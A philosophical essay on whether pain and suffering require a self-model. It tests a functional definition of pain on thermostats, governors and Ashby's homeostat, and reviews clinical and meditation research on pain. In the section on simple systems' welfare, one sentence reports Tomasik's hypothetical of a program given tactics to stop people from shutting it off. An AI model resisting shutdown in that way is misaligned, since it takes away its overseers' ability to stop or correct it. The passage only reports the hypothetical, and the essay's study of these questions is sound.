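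Simon replies that a word can refer to a natural category even if its users don't know where the category ends, just as people could refer to gold before they knew any chemistry. There would then be a fact about whether monkeys are conscious, but people would not know it. Simon is also surprised that Carruthers does not conclude that consciousness cannot be what matters morally. The book claims only that some reasonable moral theories rest on what animals want and need, which one can know without settling whether they are conscious. The 2004 argument survives the change fairly well, because its last three premises do not depend on any theory of consciousness.

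### Whether pain is already unpleasant

The strongest objection to all these views is that unpleasantness is part of pain, so a person in pain needs no further attitude to suffer. In *What makes pains unpleasant?* (2013), Bain defends a theory on which an unpleasant pain represents some condition of the body and represents it as bad. He argues that accounts based on commands, or on an inclination to stop the pain, cannot explain why unpleasant pain gives people a reason to act. Something bad happening to one's foot is a reason to move it, but an order to move it is not in itself a reason.

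Pains that do not hurt are compatible with this objection. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, pain could be a compound that usually includes painfulness. These examples would then show only that the ingredient can be missing, as caffeine is from decaffeinated coffee. The review adds that people can reject an order they know to be mistaken, whereas a severe pain continues even when they know it is a false alarm.

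The objection is most serious for Klein's view. He can reply that hunger and loneliness also hurt, so hurting is unlikely to be an ingredient of pain in particular, but according to the review, they probably don't hurt in the same way. Carruthers's 1999 view is also vulnerable, because if pain is bad only when unwanted, its badness cannot explain why people don't want it. In his 2004 paper, he allows that aversion may be built into the perception of pain, which brings his view close to Bain's.

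Massin agrees with the objectors that pain is bad before anyone reacts to it, so he has to show what the reaction adds. He points to a problem that Bain himself had raised. If suffering were only a perception of something bad in the body, people who took painkillers would be shutting out useful information, and torturers would only be giving their victims information. Massin thinks people want relief because suffering is a reaction to the badness and is unpleasant in its own right. But on his account, people already have another reason to want relief, since the pain itself is bad and a painkiller may end it.

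The objection seems right about unpleasantness, since a stubbed toe is unpleasant from the start. But two patients can find their pains equally unpleasant and mind them to very different degrees. An attitude could explain that difference, and so could Minsky's cascade, if one patient's pain disrupts more of what they are trying to do.

### A creature that hates its pain

Suppose the fox in the trap hates the pain in its leg but has no self-model. The loop account and Metzinger's conditions both imply that it cannot suffer. Fulkerson and Cohen's view allows that it can suffer, and Carruthers's view allows that it can also merit sympathy, whether or not it is conscious. Klein tentatively suggests a view on which it suffers if some part of its mind commands an end to the sensation. Massin's answer is less clear, because he says that people suffer *for the reason that* their pain feels bad, and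 a fox may not do anything for a reason in that sense.

The two sides disagree about whether a creature can hate a pain without representing it as its own. Metzinger could say the example is impossible, because a fox that wants the pain in *its* leg to stop already represents the leg as part of itself. Carruthers could reply that the fox only has to perceive the pain as being in a certain place and want it gone from there, without representing whose leg it is.

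## Whether a thermostat or a governor is in pain

Brent's definition of pain requires only an input that makes an algorithm switch to another mode specifically to make that input less likely. This seems to describe a thermostat quite well, but hardly anyone would say that a thermostat is in pain, as most people would of a fox in a trap. Brent's reposted remarks don't mention such devices; a commenter on LessWrong raised the thermostat as an objection. Other control systems test different parts of the definition.

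### The thermostat and the word "again"

A thermostat with a target of 20°C turns the heating on when the room falls below 19.5°C and off when it rises above 20.5°C. It has two modes, heating and not heating, and its designer made it switch to heating at low readings so that the room would spend less time cold. It switches back at high readings so that the room will spend less time hot, which means that if the thermostat can be in pain from cold, it can also be in pain from heat.

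A thermostat corrects each error, but nothing in it changes, so it does nothing to prevent the next one. Suppose the room warms by a degree every 15 minutes with the heating on and cools by a degree every 30 minutes with it off. A full cycle takes 45 minutes, so the thermostat gets a cold reading 32 times a day all winter.

Whether switching on the heating makes cold readings less likely depends on the time span. Over the next half hour, a cold reading is much less likely than if the heating had stayed off. Over a whole day, a thermostat with no heater would get one continuous cold reading, while the working thermostat gets 32 brief ones that add up to much less time. Brent doesn't say whether to count the number of cold readings or their total duration. Duration seems the better measure, since most people would prefer 32 brief twinges to a headache that lasted all day.

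The definition is better read as covering a short time span, and on that reading the thermostat meets it. Requiring the input to change the system's future behavior, so that the system learns something, would exclude the thermostat. But a dog with a thorn in its paw can limp without learning anything. It keeps its weight off the paw and so avoids the next jab, much as the thermostat heats the room. Requiring learning would also imply that a patient with severe amnesia, who will forget an injury within a minute, is not in pain while a nurse cleans the wound.

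This matters because "pain" is more than a technical term for Brent, who also holds that all pain in this sense is bad. If that is right, a household thermostat produces 32 bad events a day.

Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), a blog series that explains psychology in terms of control systems, proposes the narrower rule that anything that controls injury has an error signal equivalent to pain, and anything that controls danger has one equivalent to fear. A thermostat controls temperature, so its error would not be pain. But the series also argues that creatures using the same algorithm for the same purpose probably have similar experiences. Human bodies regulate temperature too, so if this argument applied to devices, a thermostat might feel cold. The series makes the argument only about animals, and makes it most confidently about mammals, which share our anatomy as well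 as our behaviour.

The blog contrasts control with a fixed response to a stimulus. Its example is an imaginary arthropod that freezes for exactly 2.5 seconds whenever a shadow passes over it and ignores every other threat. This animal has no error signal for danger, so it probably feels nothing like fear. A thermostat comes closer to control because it turns on the heating whether the room is cold from an open window or a frosty night. But the thermostat itself also gives a fixed response, to a reading below 19.5°C, and the feedback comes from the room. A reader of Slime Mold Time Mold pointed out that plants also regulate themselves like thermostats, for instance by keeping their salt levels steady, and that few scientists think plants are conscious.

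### The governor

James Watt began fitting centrifugal governors to steam engines in 1788. The engine turns a vertical shaft from which two heavy balls hang on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the valve that lets in steam. When the engine slows down, the balls sink and the valve opens.

If the arms are light and hinge at the centre of the shaft, the balls hang below the hinge at a depth of

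h = g/ω²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the speed of the shaft in radians per second. At 60 turns a minute, h is about 25 centimetres. At 66 turns it is about 20.5, so a 10 per cent increase in speed raises the balls by just over 4 centimetres.

Every change in the engine's speed moves the governor's balls a little, and the valve with them, so there is no speed at which the governor switches from one way of operating to another. If a "mode" has to be a separate way of operating, the governor is never in pain, however far the engine strays from its proper speed. But people also respond to pain by degrees. A woman with a sore hip might put slightly less weight on it with each hour of a long walk, and it would be odd to say she is not in pain because she never switched from walking to limping. If gradual changes count as changes of mode, the governor meets the definition.

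The governor also has a lasting error that the thermostat lacks. If a mill owner connects more machinery to the engine, it needs more steam, so the valve has to stay further open. This requires the balls to hang lower, which they do only when the engine runs more slowly. The engine therefore settles slightly below its old speed and stays there until the load changes. Engineers call this droop. If the governor can be in pain at all, the governor of a heavily loaded engine is in constant pain that it cannot remove, although nothing is broken. On the loop account it is not suffering, because it has no self-model.

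### The homeostat

The psychiatrist Ross Ashby built the homeostat in 1948 to show how a brain might adapt to its surroundings. It had four linked units, each with a magnetic needle whose position depended on electric currents from all four. While the needles stayed near the middle, the machine corrected small disturbances smoothly, like a governor. If a needle went outside its limits, a switch in that unit moved to the next of 25 positions, each of which changed the unit's wiring in a way Ashby had chosen at random. If the needle was still outside its limits a few seconds later, the switch moved again. The search ended when the machine found a combination of switch positions, out of 390,625 (25⁴), that kept the needles within their limits.

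Ashby meant the needles to stand for variables, such as body temperature, that an animal must keep within limits to survive. The homeostat fits Brent's definition better than a thermostat or governor does. When a needle goes outside its limits, the machine switches between separate modes, and the new wiring can also protect it, because a disturbance that used to push the needle out may no longer do so.

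The word "specifically" still applies when each new wiring is random, because Ashby designed the switching to bring the needles back. This holds even if most switches fail. If one wiring in ten were stable, the machine would need ten tries on average, and about 12 per cent of the time its first twenty tries would all fail.

Suppose an experimenter holds one of the homeostat's needles outside its limits. No wiring can bring the needle back, so the switch keeps going through its 25 positions. The homeostat is in a loop over pain that it cannot reduce, and it behaves rather like the fox that keeps pulling and biting at the trap. But nothing in the machine represents the machine itself, so on the loop account this is pain without suffering.

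### A thermostat that learns a schedule

Some household thermostats learn when to start heating. Suppose the room cools to 16°C overnight and the family wants it at 20°C by seven in the morning. On the first day the thermostat turns the heating on at seven, and the room stays below 19.5°C until about 7:52. Because the room was cold at seven, the thermostat stores an earlier starting time. The next day it starts at six, and the room reaches 20°C at seven.

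This thermostat prevents future errors as well as ending present ones, so it meets the definition even if "again" refers to the following day. Tomasik gives a reason to take such systems more seriously on the website Reducing Suffering. He thinks it is often unclear what a simple system prefers, or whether it prefers anything, but it is more natural to say that a program prefers to avoid bad events if it learns from reward and punishment and changes its actions to avoid those events in future. In a paper on such programs, he suggests that some existing ones may be marginally sentient. The thermostat is a very weak example of a learning system, since it learns only a starting time.

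### What a thermostat can believe

The computer scientist John McCarthy raised a similar problem about belief in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He argued that it is legitimate to say a machine has a belief when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He ascribed exactly three possible beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. On his account, its only goal is that the room should be OK, and it has no opinion about whether the heating is on and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

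McCarthy admitted that this was partly a provocation, because people can understand thermostats well without mentioning beliefs. It also doesn't commit him to saying that thermostats feel pain, because he ascribed mental qualities one at a time. He preferred to ascribe only as many beliefs as were needed to explain a machine's behaviour, and pain would presumably have to meet a similar standard. Saying that the thermostat minds the cold explains nothing about its behaviour that its belief and goal don't already explain.

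McCarthy also described a fault in his own heating. Upstairs was too hot because a valve had stuck, so the controller "tried" to shut off the hot water but "couldn't", and it didn't know that it couldn't. McCarthy wanted a system that would know whether its actions had worked, report its failures and adapt to them. In the meantime, the household turned everything off until the house had cooled, then let both floors warm up together.

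A thermostat with a broken heater has an error it cannot remove, and it keeps calling for heat. By Brent's definitions, it is in pain but not suffering, because it has no self-model. The improvement McCarthy wanted would give it part of a self-model.

### A thermostat that predicts its own cold

A programmer could supply the rest in a few lines:

```
cold = max(0, 20 - room_temperature)
i_am_cold = cold + 0.5 * i_will_be_cold
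i_will_be_cold = 0 if heater_works else i_am_cold
if i_am_cold > 0.5:
    try_heater()
    wait(60 / i_am_cold)    # minutes
```

The thermostat runs these lines over and over. It records how cold it is, predicts how cold it will be, and adds half of the prediction to its error on the next pass. It sets `heater_works` by checking whether its last attempt warmed the room.

Suppose the heater breaks and the room stays at 17°C. The prediction starts at zero, so the recorded cold is 3 degrees on the first pass. Because the thermostat feeds back half of its prediction (a gain of 0.5), the recorded cold then climbs towards 6 degrees, twice the real error. The wait before the thermostat tries the heater again also falls gradually, from 20 minutes towards 10.

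This thermostat meets the stated conditions of the loop account. It has an input that it works to reduce, a representation of its own present and future states, and a loop that starts because it cannot reduce the input. Yet it is very hard to believe that these few lines could turn a device incapable of suffering into one that suffers. Either the account needs a further condition or its supporters must accept that this thermostat suffers.

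The thermostat's self-model doesn't depend on the names of its variables. One variable tracks whether its own heater works, and another predicts its own future error. Someone might object that this isn't a real self-model, because the code would work just as well if the programmer renamed `i_am_cold` as `x`. Tomasik makes a similar point about a script that prints "I'm conscious that my input was 42", which few people would accept as evidence of introspection. But a report can be empty in a way that these variables are not, since they affect what the thermostat does next.

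A better objection is that the thermostat's self-model is too crude. McCarthy distinguishes four levels of self-consciousness. At the first, a system can constantly observe or control some of its own states, such as the position of its joints. At the second, it has a term for itself as one lasting object among others, and at the third, it views itself as one actor among others. At the fourth and most demanding level, it applies ideas such as "wants" and "can" to itself, has beliefs about its past and imagines its future. The thermostat can control its own switch and make a simple prediction, but it has no idea of itself as an object. A supporter of the loop account could require such an idea, but they would need a reason besides wanting to exclude thermostats, and a programmer could probably meet the requirement with a longer program.

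### Accepting a very small moral claim

Tomasik would accept that simple systems count a little. In Reducing Suffering's *Machine Sentience and Robot Rights*, he calls a thermostat marginally intelligent because it detects the temperature and keeps it roughly constant. He thinks consciousness, like intelligence, comes in degrees. Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with him record a broader view, that everything fits the concept of consciousness to some nonzero degree and that abilities such as reinforcement learning improve the fit.

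Tomasik proposes a formula for how much such cases matter:

value(P) = Σ value(Cᵢ) × plausibility(P, Cᵢ)

P is a physical event or system, each Cᵢ is a concept that might apply to it, and the plausibility is how well that concept fits. He gives the example of killing an enemy in a video game. Frustrating a being's goals might have a value of −100, but the enemy is so simple that it barely has goals, so the product of plausibility and value is small. If the plausibility of applying "suffering" to a thermostat were one in a million and suffering also had a value of −100, the product would be −0.0001.

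One problem is that Tomasik requires the plausibilities to add up to 1, so a better fit with one concept leaves less plausibility for the others. This makes sense for rival interpretations, but as he notes, a stubbed toe can be a case of pain and of a frustrated preference at once.

If a simple system has welfare, that welfare might be positive. Tomasik considers a program that finds the shortest route through a network. It might be happy because it almost always succeeds, or unhappy because it spends almost all its running time without having succeeded. He imagines giving the program concepts of itself, its goal and its progress, along with tactics to stop people from shutting it off. This would strengthen its apparent preference for reaching the goal, but he still couldn't say whether its welfare was positive or negative. The thermostat with a broken heater is a somewhat clearer case because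 it never reaches its target, but a self-model alone doesn't make its state bad.

The main problem with this reply is that it has no obvious stopping point. Two electrons that repel each other could be said to prefer being further apart. Tomasik writes that people who find such arguments convincing should probably worry far more about fundamental physics than about software, because there is so much more of it. He says he doesn't feel much concern for present-day software. But anyone who grants a thermostat even a tiny moral claim needs to explain whether enough tiny claims could outweigh a person's.

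Tomasik (2013) argued that unconscious processes in people's own bodies, such as the management of blood sugar, don't matter because people cannot tell from the inside how their bodies carry them out. In 2016 he softened this view, adding that it is hard to say what being able to "tell" requires, since a person might be unable to speak or move, and simpler processes in the brain might also distinguish themselves in some way. He has also said that people must choose what to count as suffering, whereas they can simply measure mass. On that view, whether a thermostat suffers depends partly on what people decide to care about, so further facts about thermostats would not settle the question.

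### Asking for more than feedback

Another response is to grant thermostats minimal sentience but deny that they suffer. A post on LessWrong argues for this after raising the possibility that all feedback is suffering, which would mean that almost every physical process suffers. It defines desire as any push towards or away from a state, and suffering as an unpleasant experience of having such a desire. On these definitions, feedback is desire but not necessarily suffering. According to the post, integrated information theory, a mathematical theory that measures consciousness by how far a system works as a unified whole, would probably give thermostats a minimal score, but they are unlikely to have negative experiences of their desires.

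This reply depends entirely on negative valence, and another commenter on the forum asks what that would mean for a thermostat. If valence is only a push away from a state, a thermostat's cold reading has negative valence. But if valence is how a state feels, the reply needs an account of feeling, which Brent's definition doesn't include. The post also leaves open whether simple systems might have states like suffering that don't involve emotion.

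The commenter who raised the thermostat as an objection thinks people judge pain by human standards. The commenter cares about a signal that a system works to reduce only if it comes with many of the things that accompany pain in humans, including certain emotions, effects on memory and perhaps some bodily reactions.

This rules out all the devices above, but it might also rule out a Martian in agony whose mind worked differently from ours, and functional accounts were supposed to allow for Martians. It is also unclear how many human features are enough. A programmer could give the thermostat a lasting record of its coldest nights and an alarm that grew louder as the night went on, and each addition would make it slightly more like a person in pain. And what the commenter cares about is a separate question from what is in pain, since someone might be in pain in a way that other people never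 learn to care about.

### Consciousness as a steam engine

In *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness*, Rob Bensinger considers whether consciousness is like a machine, which either works or doesn't, or like mass, which even very small things have. He favours the first view and compares consciousness to a piston steam engine. The category of piston steam engines is slightly fuzzy, because engineers can build them in many ways and some other machines are quite similar. But there is no smooth progression from a rock to a steam engine, because the parts have to work together and the machine does not work at all without enough of them.

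Watt's governor was part of a steam engine, but a governor by itself is not a weak steam engine, because it cannot turn heat into motion. Similarly, feedback could be part of the mechanism that produces pain without being a small amount of pain.

Bensinger thinks people find gradual views plausible because they don't know how consciousness works. He compares them to someone who has never seen inside a steam engine and so might easily believe that every complicated machine is a little like one. Tomasik replies that the comparison doesn't show how far to generalise. A person who points at a steam engine and says they love "that" might mean this particular engine, piston engines, all engines or all machines. He adds that someone who cares only about exactly what is happening in their own head is an egoist, and that most people want to generalise further. Bensinger answers that human values point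 to a particular kind of mind, whose details people can discover even if they can't describe them yet.

A weakness of Bensinger's reply is that nobody has a list of the essential parts. This matters little for thermostats, which have so few parts that they almost certainly lack something essential, but it matters much more for animals. Bensinger guesses that the chance of chickens having the relevant kind of mind is between 10 and 40 per cent, so his view leaves chickens uncertain while giving a confident answer about thermostats, which few people were unsure about.

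### Requiring consciousness

The simplest reply is to add consciousness to the definition of pain, as Metzinger does in his conditions for suffering. Most people would then say that a thermostat is not in pain because it isn't conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers shows how hard it is to defend this answer by identifying something that consciousness requires and a thermostat lacks.

In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers responds to Lloyd's use of very simple neural networks as models of consciousness. He reasons that if a network with five units can be such a model, we should also learn something from one with a single unit, so he asks what it is like to be a thermostat. Like a network, a thermostat turns an input into an output, and it captures the most obvious distinction in temperature, between hot and cold.

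Chalmers looks for a functional requirement for consciousness that would exclude the thermostat. Requiring a creature to report its experiences would also exclude dogs and cats. Requiring it to think about its experiences seems too strict, since people apparently experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about them. Requiring complexity is hard to justify, because complexity matters only for what it makes possible. Living things need it to adapt and reproduce, but it is hard to say what experience needs it for. Colour vision, for example, seems to depend essentially on the brain making distinctions and using them to control behaviour. A thermostat does that too, in a very simple way, so Chalmers thinks it just possible that there is something it is like to be one.

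Even if a thermostat had experiences, it might not be in pain. Chalmers imagines a traumatised creature that has lost every kind of experience except hot and cold. It could experience both without finding either unpleasant. His argument makes it harder to rule out experience in thermostats but gives no reason to think the experience would be bad.

Chalmers also argues that such models cannot explain why there is any experience at all. They may explain how a system distinguishes hot from cold and acts on the difference, but a more complex model would only explain more abilities of the same kind. Functionalists would disagree. If Chalmers is right, an engineer could understand every line of the self-predicting thermostat's code and still not know whether it was suffering. Adding consciousness to Brent's definition would then make it much less useful, because people could no longer identify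 pain just by finding out what an input does.

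## Whether suffering depends on modelling oneself

According to the loop account, Metzinger and Jonathan Nagel, nothing suffers without a self-model. If so, changing how people represent themselves should change how much they suffer, even when the pain stays the same. The most direct evidence about self-models comes from human patients and volunteers, because they can say whether a pain bothers them.

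Thinking about oneself might make suffering worse without being necessary for it, so finding that suffering changes with self-modelling would not prove that it requires a self-model. Researchers would need evidence that suffering stops when the self-model is gone, and nearly everyone they have tested still had one.

### Pain asymbolia

Patients with pain asymbolia say they feel pain, but they may laugh at a pinprick and hold out another part of the body to be pricked. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first case in 1928, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at only about 30.

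*Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) describes the most careful study of pain asymbolia, published in 1988 by the neurologist Marcelo Berthier and two colleagues. They tested six patients with damage in and around the insula, a region of cortex folded into the side of the brain. The researchers pricked and pinched the patients, squeezed their tendons, and threatened them with slaps, punches and needles to the eyes. The patients hardly flinched, and some remained cheerful.

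Three of them also took a test with an electric current. They first called the current painful at a fairly normal level, 5.1 milliamps on average, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. But the gap between that point and the point at which they could stand no more was over 600 per cent wider than in the healthy group.

Nikola Grahek concluded that pain in asymbolia is no longer unpleasant. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that the patients have instead lost a general capacity to care about their bodies, which fits his theory that pains are commands to protect the body. The patients' calm when threatened favours Klein. Someone whose pains had merely stopped being unpleasant might ignore a slap, but would still have a good reason to dodge a needle that could blind them. But *When Pain Isn't Painful*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, points out that the patients talk as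 if their pain is not unpleasant, rather than as if its unpleasantness no longer moves them. Bain combines the two views and holds that the patients lack both the unpleasantness and the capacity to care about their bodies.

None of this yet involves a self-model. A patient could represent her body accurately, know that it is hers and still not care what happens to it. Gerrans (2024) introduces a self-model in *Pain suffering and the self*. He thinks the back part of the insula combines signals from the body into a feeling of being an embodied self. After damage there, the brain still processes nociceptive signals but no longer attributes them to the self, so the patient has no reason to be upset by them. Gerrans compares this to depersonalization, a condition in which people feel detached from their own experiences. One person with the condition said of a pain that "it feels as if it were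 somebody else's".

If Gerrans is right, asymbolia is the best human evidence for the self-model claim, because the pain remains while its ownership and the suffering disappear together. But his explanation predicts that patients will disown their pains. Gerrans mentions reports of this kind, but the one he quotes is the remark about depersonalization. In 1937, a patient with asymbolia said of a painful stimulus, "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me", which doesn't sound like disowning the pain.

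Griffith and Kind doubt that patients with asymbolia feel pain. Most had trouble understanding or producing speech, which makes their reports hard to interpret. When doctors asked one woman whether a prick had hurt, she said it had, but that she didn't know what it was and perhaps her heart hurt. In a 1948 study of four patients, two insisted that a needle didn't hurt even when it drew blood. Griffith and Kind conclude that philosophers should stop using asymbolia as an example of pain until there is better evidence.

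Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, reply that one clear case is enough to show that one mental process can occur without another, and that some of the patients had no speech problems. They add that people with such a strange experience would struggle to describe it, and that those who never call anything painful may have a different condition. This is a good defence of the view that some asymbolic patients feel pain, but it doesn't explain why they don't mind it, and the self-model claim depends on that explanation.

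### Morphine and frontal surgery

Some patients on morphine report being indifferent to their pain. Duval and Klein note that this is much more common than asymbolia, but that the effect is short-lived and the reports come from people who are "very, very high". Gerrans cites evidence that low doses of morphine mainly suppress activity in brain regions linked to distress.

*Morphine modulation of pain processing in medial and lateral pain pathways* cautions that opioids can also dull the sensation of pain, depending on the dose. It cites a study in which 0.03 milligrams of morphine per kilogram weakened rats' avoidance of a place they associated with painful inflammation. Dulling their response to painful pressure took 1 milligram per kilogram, over 30 times as much. So morphine may relieve aversion at doses too low to affect sensation. But this isn't evidence that it does so by changing a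 self-model, because the drug might act on the aversion directly and leave the rat's self-model unchanged.

Surgeons once treated unbearable chronic pain by lobotomy, which cuts connections to the front of the brain. According to Gerrans, these patients said their pain was as intense as before, and they still flinched, sometimes more than before the operation. But neither the pain nor the prospect of more pain troubled them. The loop account would predict this result if the operation stopped people from dwelling on their future pain. However, lobotomy also flattened their emotions in general, so they might have been just as untroubled by other misfortunes, such as losing their savings.

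A more limited operation, anterior cingulotomy, destroys part of the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain's midline. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues review the results in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (2015). Early surgeons reported that patients still felt pain but were less distressed by it, though most of these studies had poor controls. In a later study, most patients reported mild improvement after a year and tended to brood less about their pain, but still had a good deal of it. The only two studies to test a patient with painful heat found that ratings of both intensity and unpleasantness rose after surgery.

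The reduced brooding suggests that thoughts about one's own pain can add to suffering, but the heat tests suggest that pain can be very unpleasant without them.

### A man without an insula

Feinstein and colleagues also tested a man they call Roger. At 28 he survived a brain infection that destroyed 90 per cent of his insula, 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala, a region involved in fear. When he was 55, the researchers had him put each hand into circulating water at 0°C on two days and keep it there as long as he could. He lasted 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. On three of the four trials his ratings reached the top of the scale, and on one he shouted, "I want it out!"

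Roger's case is a problem for Gerrans's account. The back of Roger's insula was gone on both sides, so the account predicts that his pain would not feel like his own or bother him, but it bothered him more than it bothers most people. Gerrans could answer that Roger's brain had had 27 years to reorganise, which Feinstein and colleagues think is plausible, whereas Berthier tested his patients soon after their strokes. But if the brain can rebuild the ability to mind pain without an insula, we cannot learn much about what minding pain requires by studying damage to the insula.

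Other tests showed that Roger's self-awareness was remarkably well preserved, so he is not an example of suffering without a self-model. But his amnesia is so severe that the experimenters repeated the rating instructions every 30 seconds, so his distress in the water didn't depend on remembering it in detail from one minute to the next. On the loop account, he was not suffering at all, because he could end the pain by taking his hand out, but his shouting makes it hard to believe that he wasn't suffering.

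Roger also understood that a reason can make pain easier to bear. He has diabetes, and he told the interviewer that pricking his finger for a blood test hurts but bothers him less because he has to do it. His view of what the pain is for changes in this case, but he doesn't have to see himself any differently.

### Hypnosis

A hypnotist can try to change a single aspect of pain, whereas brain damage and drugs change many things at once. In *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997), Pierre Rainville and colleagues used hypnosis to change how unpleasant a pain was without changing how intense it felt.

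In the experiment described in *Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic Modulation of Pain Sensation* (Rainville, 1998), volunteers put a hand into water at 45 to 47.5°C for a minute while a scanner measured blood flow in their brains. Under hypnosis, they heard suggestions that the experience would be either more or less unpleasant. Their ratings of unpleasantness changed as suggested, but their ratings of intensity hardly changed. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with unpleasantness, while activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which is more closely tied to the intensity of a sensation, did not change significantly.

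Hypnotic suggestions could change how unpleasant people rated a pain without changing how intense they rated it. In a second experiment, suggestions about intensity changed both ratings.

The first experiment scanned only eight people. In the online discussion *Neural Bases of Hypnosis*, Rainville explained that the team had chosen them from earlier sessions because their unpleasantness ratings changed most and their intensity ratings least. This was a sensible way to find which brain regions go with unpleasantness, but it can't show how many people can separate unpleasantness from intensity. *Pain and the emotional brain* notes that the two ratings usually rise and fall together and that attempts to study them separately are rare. There is still no compelling evidence that people in general can change one without the other by purely mental means.

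To reduce unpleasantness, the hypnotist said that "a sensation of comfort and well-being" would sweep through the hand and spread to the whole body. In Rainville's summary, the hypnotist didn't ask anyone to stop regarding the pain as theirs, so unpleasantness can apparently fall without that change in the self-model. Feeling comfort spread through one's body could itself count as a change in the self-model, but if every change in how a person feels counts, no experiment could separate feelings from the self-model. The suggestion may also have added a pleasant feeling and left the original unpleasantness in place.

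The brain scans do little to settle this. They show that cingulate activity accompanies unpleasantness without showing that it causes it, and Roger had almost no anterior cingulate cortex. *Neurofeedback of the difference in activation of the anterior cingulate cortex* reports another experiment, in which volunteers practised changing the balance of activity between their cingulate and insula during painful stimulation. Their pain ratings did not change significantly, even among those who learned to do it.

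### Meditation

Meditation is a more direct test, because many meditators deliberately try to change how they relate to themselves. In *Disentangling self from pain*, Riegner, Posey and colleagues (2023) tested the old idea that mindfulness reduces pain by weakening people's tendency to judge it in relation to themselves.

Researchers applied painful heat to the calves of 40 volunteers and scanned their brains. Half of the volunteers then had four 20-minute training sessions in which they concentrated on their breathing and let thoughts and feelings pass without judging them. The other half listened to an audiobook. When the heat was applied again, the first group meditated while the second rested with their eyes closed. WellSpa 360's *Study Reveals How Mindfulness Meditation Reduces Pain* reports that in the meditating group, pain intensity fell by 32 per cent and unpleasantness by 33 per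 cent.

The scans measured activity in the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the rest of the brain, and in the default mode network, a set of regions active when people think about themselves. During meditation the two became less synchronised, particularly in a part of the network called the precuneus, and people with a larger drop in synchronisation had more pain relief. Fadel Zeidan, who worked on the study, thinks this could matter for people with lasting pain. ScienceBlog's *Mindfulness meditation reduces pain by separating it from the self* quotes him as saying that their pain "becomes a part of who they are" and that this makes their suffering worse.

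The result is weaker evidence for the self-model claim than it seems. The pain's intensity fell by as much as its unpleasantness, and on almost any account a person with less pain will tend to suffer less. Supporting the claim would require cases where suffering changes while the pain stays the same.

Attention could also explain the scans. Miltner, Franz and Naumann (2024), in *Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain*, describe the precuneus as an important hub for attention. The meditators were attending to their breath, so the connection between the thalamus and precuneus might have weakened because they were paying less attention to their legs. Riegner and colleagues found that pain relief was also associated with weaker connections from the thalamus to the prefrontal and primary somatosensory cortex, so the change was not limited to regions involved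 in thinking about oneself.

People who have spent four sessions learning to meditate may also expect it to help, whereas audiobook listeners have no reason to expect listening to help. *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes* found that a placebo can change brain activity related to emotion and thought without changing activity related to nociception. Someone who believes a treatment works may therefore find a pain less bad without seeing themselves any differently.

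Zeidan's group had already tried to rule out expectation in an earlier trial, described in *Pain, mindfulness, and placebo*. The trial had 75 volunteers in four groups. One group learned mindfulness over four days and another listened to a book. A third received an inert cream that the researchers called lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and said would work better with each application. The fourth practised a sham meditation that they believed was real. Real meditation reduced pain more than the cream or the sham, so expectation is probably not the whole explanation. But real training might also be better than sham training at directing attention or getting people to judge a pain less harshly.

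Evidence from experienced meditators comes closer to supporting the claim that suffering depends on a self-model. *Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief* describes a 2013 study by Lutz and colleagues that compared 14 long-term practitioners with 14 beginners. Both groups rated painful heat as equally intense, but the experts found it significantly less unpleasant. *Altered Neural Activity Associated with Mindfulness during Nociception* reports that each expert had meditated for over 10,000 hours. That review found that people who practise mindfulness report less unpleasantness fairly consistently, but lower intensity less consistently.

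The experts also had less activity in anxiety-related brain regions before the heat arrived. They may have minded the pain less because they hadn't dreaded it. This fits the loop account, but people can stop dreading something while still representing their future. It is also possible that calm people are more likely to keep meditating for 10,000 hours.

During the heat, the experts had more activity than beginners in the middle part of the cingulate cortex, although they found the heat less unpleasant. Rainville's volunteers, by contrast, had less cingulate activity when unpleasantness fell. The two studies may not have measured exactly the same regions, but the difference in their results is a reason not to treat cingulate activity as a measure of suffering.

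People can get some of the same benefit without years of practice. In *Acceptance-Based Emotion Regulation Reduces Subjective and Physiological Pain Responses*, volunteers who tried to accept painful heat found it less unpleasant and, to a lesser extent, less intense. Acceptance changes how a person responds to pain, but it can leave their self-model intact, since a person can accept that their own leg hurts and will go on hurting.

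It is also unclear which self these studies concern. Gerrans associates the default mode network with the narrative self, or life story, and the insula with the bodily self. Metzinger's conditions require only a minimal self, and Brent's loop requires only a representation of one's own present and future states. Even if meditation works by quietening the narrative self, it may leave the minimal self and this representation in place. Its effect would then support Zeidan's claim that people suffer more when pain becomes part of their identity, but it wouldn't show that a creature without a narrative self cannot suffer.

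### Infants and people with severe dementia

A newborn baby cries and pulls its foot away when a nurse pricks its heel. It has no life story and probably no expectations about tomorrow, though it may have a simple sense of its own body. If it is conscious, it might therefore meet Metzinger's conditions but not those of the loop account. To most people, a baby who has screamed with stomach pain for two hours is clearly suffering, though the screaming wouldn't convince Yudkowsky. A theory that implies the baby isn't suffering needs strong evidence.

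Severe dementia could be a better test because the patient once suffered in the ordinary way and could describe it. As the disease progresses, a woman might forget her own history, then stop recognising her family, and eventually be unable to say who she is. Researchers could follow her for several years to see whether an aching hip distressed her less as she lost each of these abilities. If suffering depends on a rich self-model, her distress should fade even while the signals from her hip continue. If suffering needs only a bodily self, her distress might last until very late in the disease.

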